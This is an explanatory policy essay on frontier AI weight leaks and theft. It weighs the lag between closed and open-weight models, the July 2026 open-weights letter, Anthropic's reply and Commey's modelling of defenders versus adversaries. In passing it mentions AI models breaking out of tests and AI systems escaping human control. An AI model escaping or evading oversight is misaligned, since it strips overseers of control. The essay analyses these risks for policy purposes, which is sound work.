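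Forecasts are especially useful against leaks because they let defenders start preparing before there are any weights to steal. If defenders foresee a capability six months before any model has it, and the lag is four months, they have ten months to prepare. If the weights leaked on release day, they would still have at least six months, whereas defenders who only started preparing that day would have none.

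Toner's plan can still fail. She thinks several new threats arriving within a few years could overwhelm any preparation, and that someone could find a way to make already public models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Securing the weights first

Toner wrote partly in response to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep models that could cause catastrophes away from terrorists and other malicious users. She describes their plan as having three main defences: tracking advanced chips, locking down access to weights, and building safeguards into models. A leak would be a failure of the second.

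In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues give a good reason to fear theft. A thief would face none of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that now encourage companies to deploy their models carefully. Stolen weights could therefore carry the same risks as open-weight models without any of the precautions an open-weight developer might take, such as testing a model before deciding whether to publish it.

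In a newsletter discussing models that break out of tests, the Center for AI Safety said it thinks computer security will take years to catch up with what AI can do, and that there may be many more incidents unless developers slow down. The same security weaknesses would help a human thief. If the Center is right, a policy of securing weights before training stronger models would mean a long pause, which developers would have to agree on.

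Halving the leak rate adds a day to a four-month lag, so the public buffer gives only modest support for putting weight security first. Security matters more against a state that steals weights and keeps them to itself. Commey concludes that once a state has an adequate substitute, by theft or otherwise, withholding the model no longer slows that state down but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding then makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by everyone else to outweigh that loss.

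### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), while the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Other companies signed later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI.

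Most of the letter is about competition and cost, but the signatories also wrote that closed models are not inherently safe because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. They acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after release.

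The possibility of a breach is a weak argument for publishing frontier weights, because publication always releases the weights and breaches happen only occasionally. If a company published its best model on the first day, there would be no lag, whereas keeping the model closed would leave an average lag of 3.5 months even at 0.8 leaks a year. Fewer closed developers would mean fewer places to steal a frontier model from, but each failure would affect more customers.

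The signatories have a better case on defence, since Hugging Face's staff did need an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in. But they used GLM-5.2, which was already public. The episode supports having strong open-weight models available, but it does not show that defenders needed the weights of the very best model.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and pointed out that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years at best.

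Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. Tests before release would not cover a model that leaked first. To cover leaks, developers would have to test a model before giving many of their own staff access to it, and repeat the tests as training continued. Amodei admitted that the tests would have to be global, so China would need to agree.

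Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Before Anthropic commented on the letter, The Next Web pointed out that the White House had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. It also noted that Anthropic had spent June arguing that restrictions punish defenders, when the government was restricting Anthropic's own model. The Next Web added that none of this made the safety case wrong, and the strength of the biological example does not depend on who gives it.

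If a defence takes years to build, as in Amodei's example, a four-month lag is far too short even without a leak. Someone who shares his fear should want either a much longer delay, which would depend heavily on weight security, or preparations that begin long before the capability exists.

### Who actually has to wait

The buffer argument depends on closed weights delaying the people who would do harm. Commey asks whether closed weights delay defenders more than attackers. A state agency or organised criminal group may be able to get the capability in other ways, such as theft or distillation, but volunteers who maintain free software usually cannot.

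In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries get a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. If the developer published nothing, 61% of these adversaries and 50% of defenders would have one a year after release. Publishing the weights would therefore increase defenders' access more than sophisticated adversaries'. It would also help small-time attackers, who would otherwise have almost no access to the capability.

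Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and publishing the weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. Commey chose the input ranges to illustrate how the forces interact, rather than estimating them from data, and warns that the shares are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, the closed policy's share rose to 32%.

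At realistic rates, leaks make a closed policy only slightly less attractive in this model, because they give adversaries substitutes sooner. If leaks accounted for 0.1 of the adversaries' baseline rate of 0.95 substitutes a year, preventing every leak would lengthen their average wait by only about six weeks, because the rest would still come from distillation, foreign releases and independent development.

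The model assumes that each group finds a substitute independently, but a public leak gives one to adversaries and defenders on the same day, even if few small defenders could afford the hardware to run it. It also ignores the chance that defenders chosen for early access leak the AI model. If they receive copies of the weights, each additional recipient adds both protection and risk. Anthropic reduced that risk with Mythos Preview by letting about 40 companies use it as a service, though a private chat group still gained access.

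### Whether the lag returns after a leak

The best defence of the buffer argument is that leaks will happen from time to time, but each gives the public only one model, and its developer is already working on a better one. Once that comes out, uncontrolled users are behind again. Suppose a model leaks on release day, its successor comes out three months later, and open-weight developers would have matched the leaked model after four months. From the fourth month on, uncontrolled users are where they would have been without the leak.

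Events after the LLaMA and miqu leaks fit this account, but neither model was at the frontier, so these two cases cannot show whether a lag would return after a more serious leak or theft.

The defence works well for harms that depend on how far attackers are behind defenders. If a criminal has last season's best hacking model and a bank has this season's, the bank may still be able to protect itself if it uses the newer model in time. The defence is much weaker for harms that depend on a fixed level of capability. If the leaked model is the first that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its successor does not take that ability away. Up to four months of preparation time would be permanently lost, though an open-weight release would have ended the preparation after those four months anyway.

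A leak might also shorten the lag for later models, because open-weight developers could study the leaked weights and train on as many of the model's answers as they could afford to generate. If the lag fell from four months to three, open models would match each later closed model a month sooner until the effect wore off. The open-source work that followed LLaMA suggests that this is possible, but nobody has measured the effect.

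A leak would also be evidence that more are coming. Using the earlier estimate of how far one leak would shift the odds on the leak rate, the chance of a leak in the following year would rise from about 7% to about 23%. A leaked model that was good at hacking could raise that chance further by helping someone steal its successor. Developers would probably improve their security in response, which would lower it.

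The blog Astral Codex Ten offers a version of the defence in which AI systems themselves are the threat. If developers learn to make closed models safe but open-weight ones are dangerous, the closed models will have about six months to warn people, prepare and plan. A leak would damage this version more than the others, because someone could remove the safeguards from the leaked weights and create a dangerous system as capable as the safe one. People would still have help from the original model and any equally good ones from rival developers, but they would lose the six months.

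All these replies assume that open-weight developers will soon match whatever leaks. If governments stopped them from publishing strong models for two years, a leak on the first day would give the public the capability two years before a lawful release, instead of four months before.
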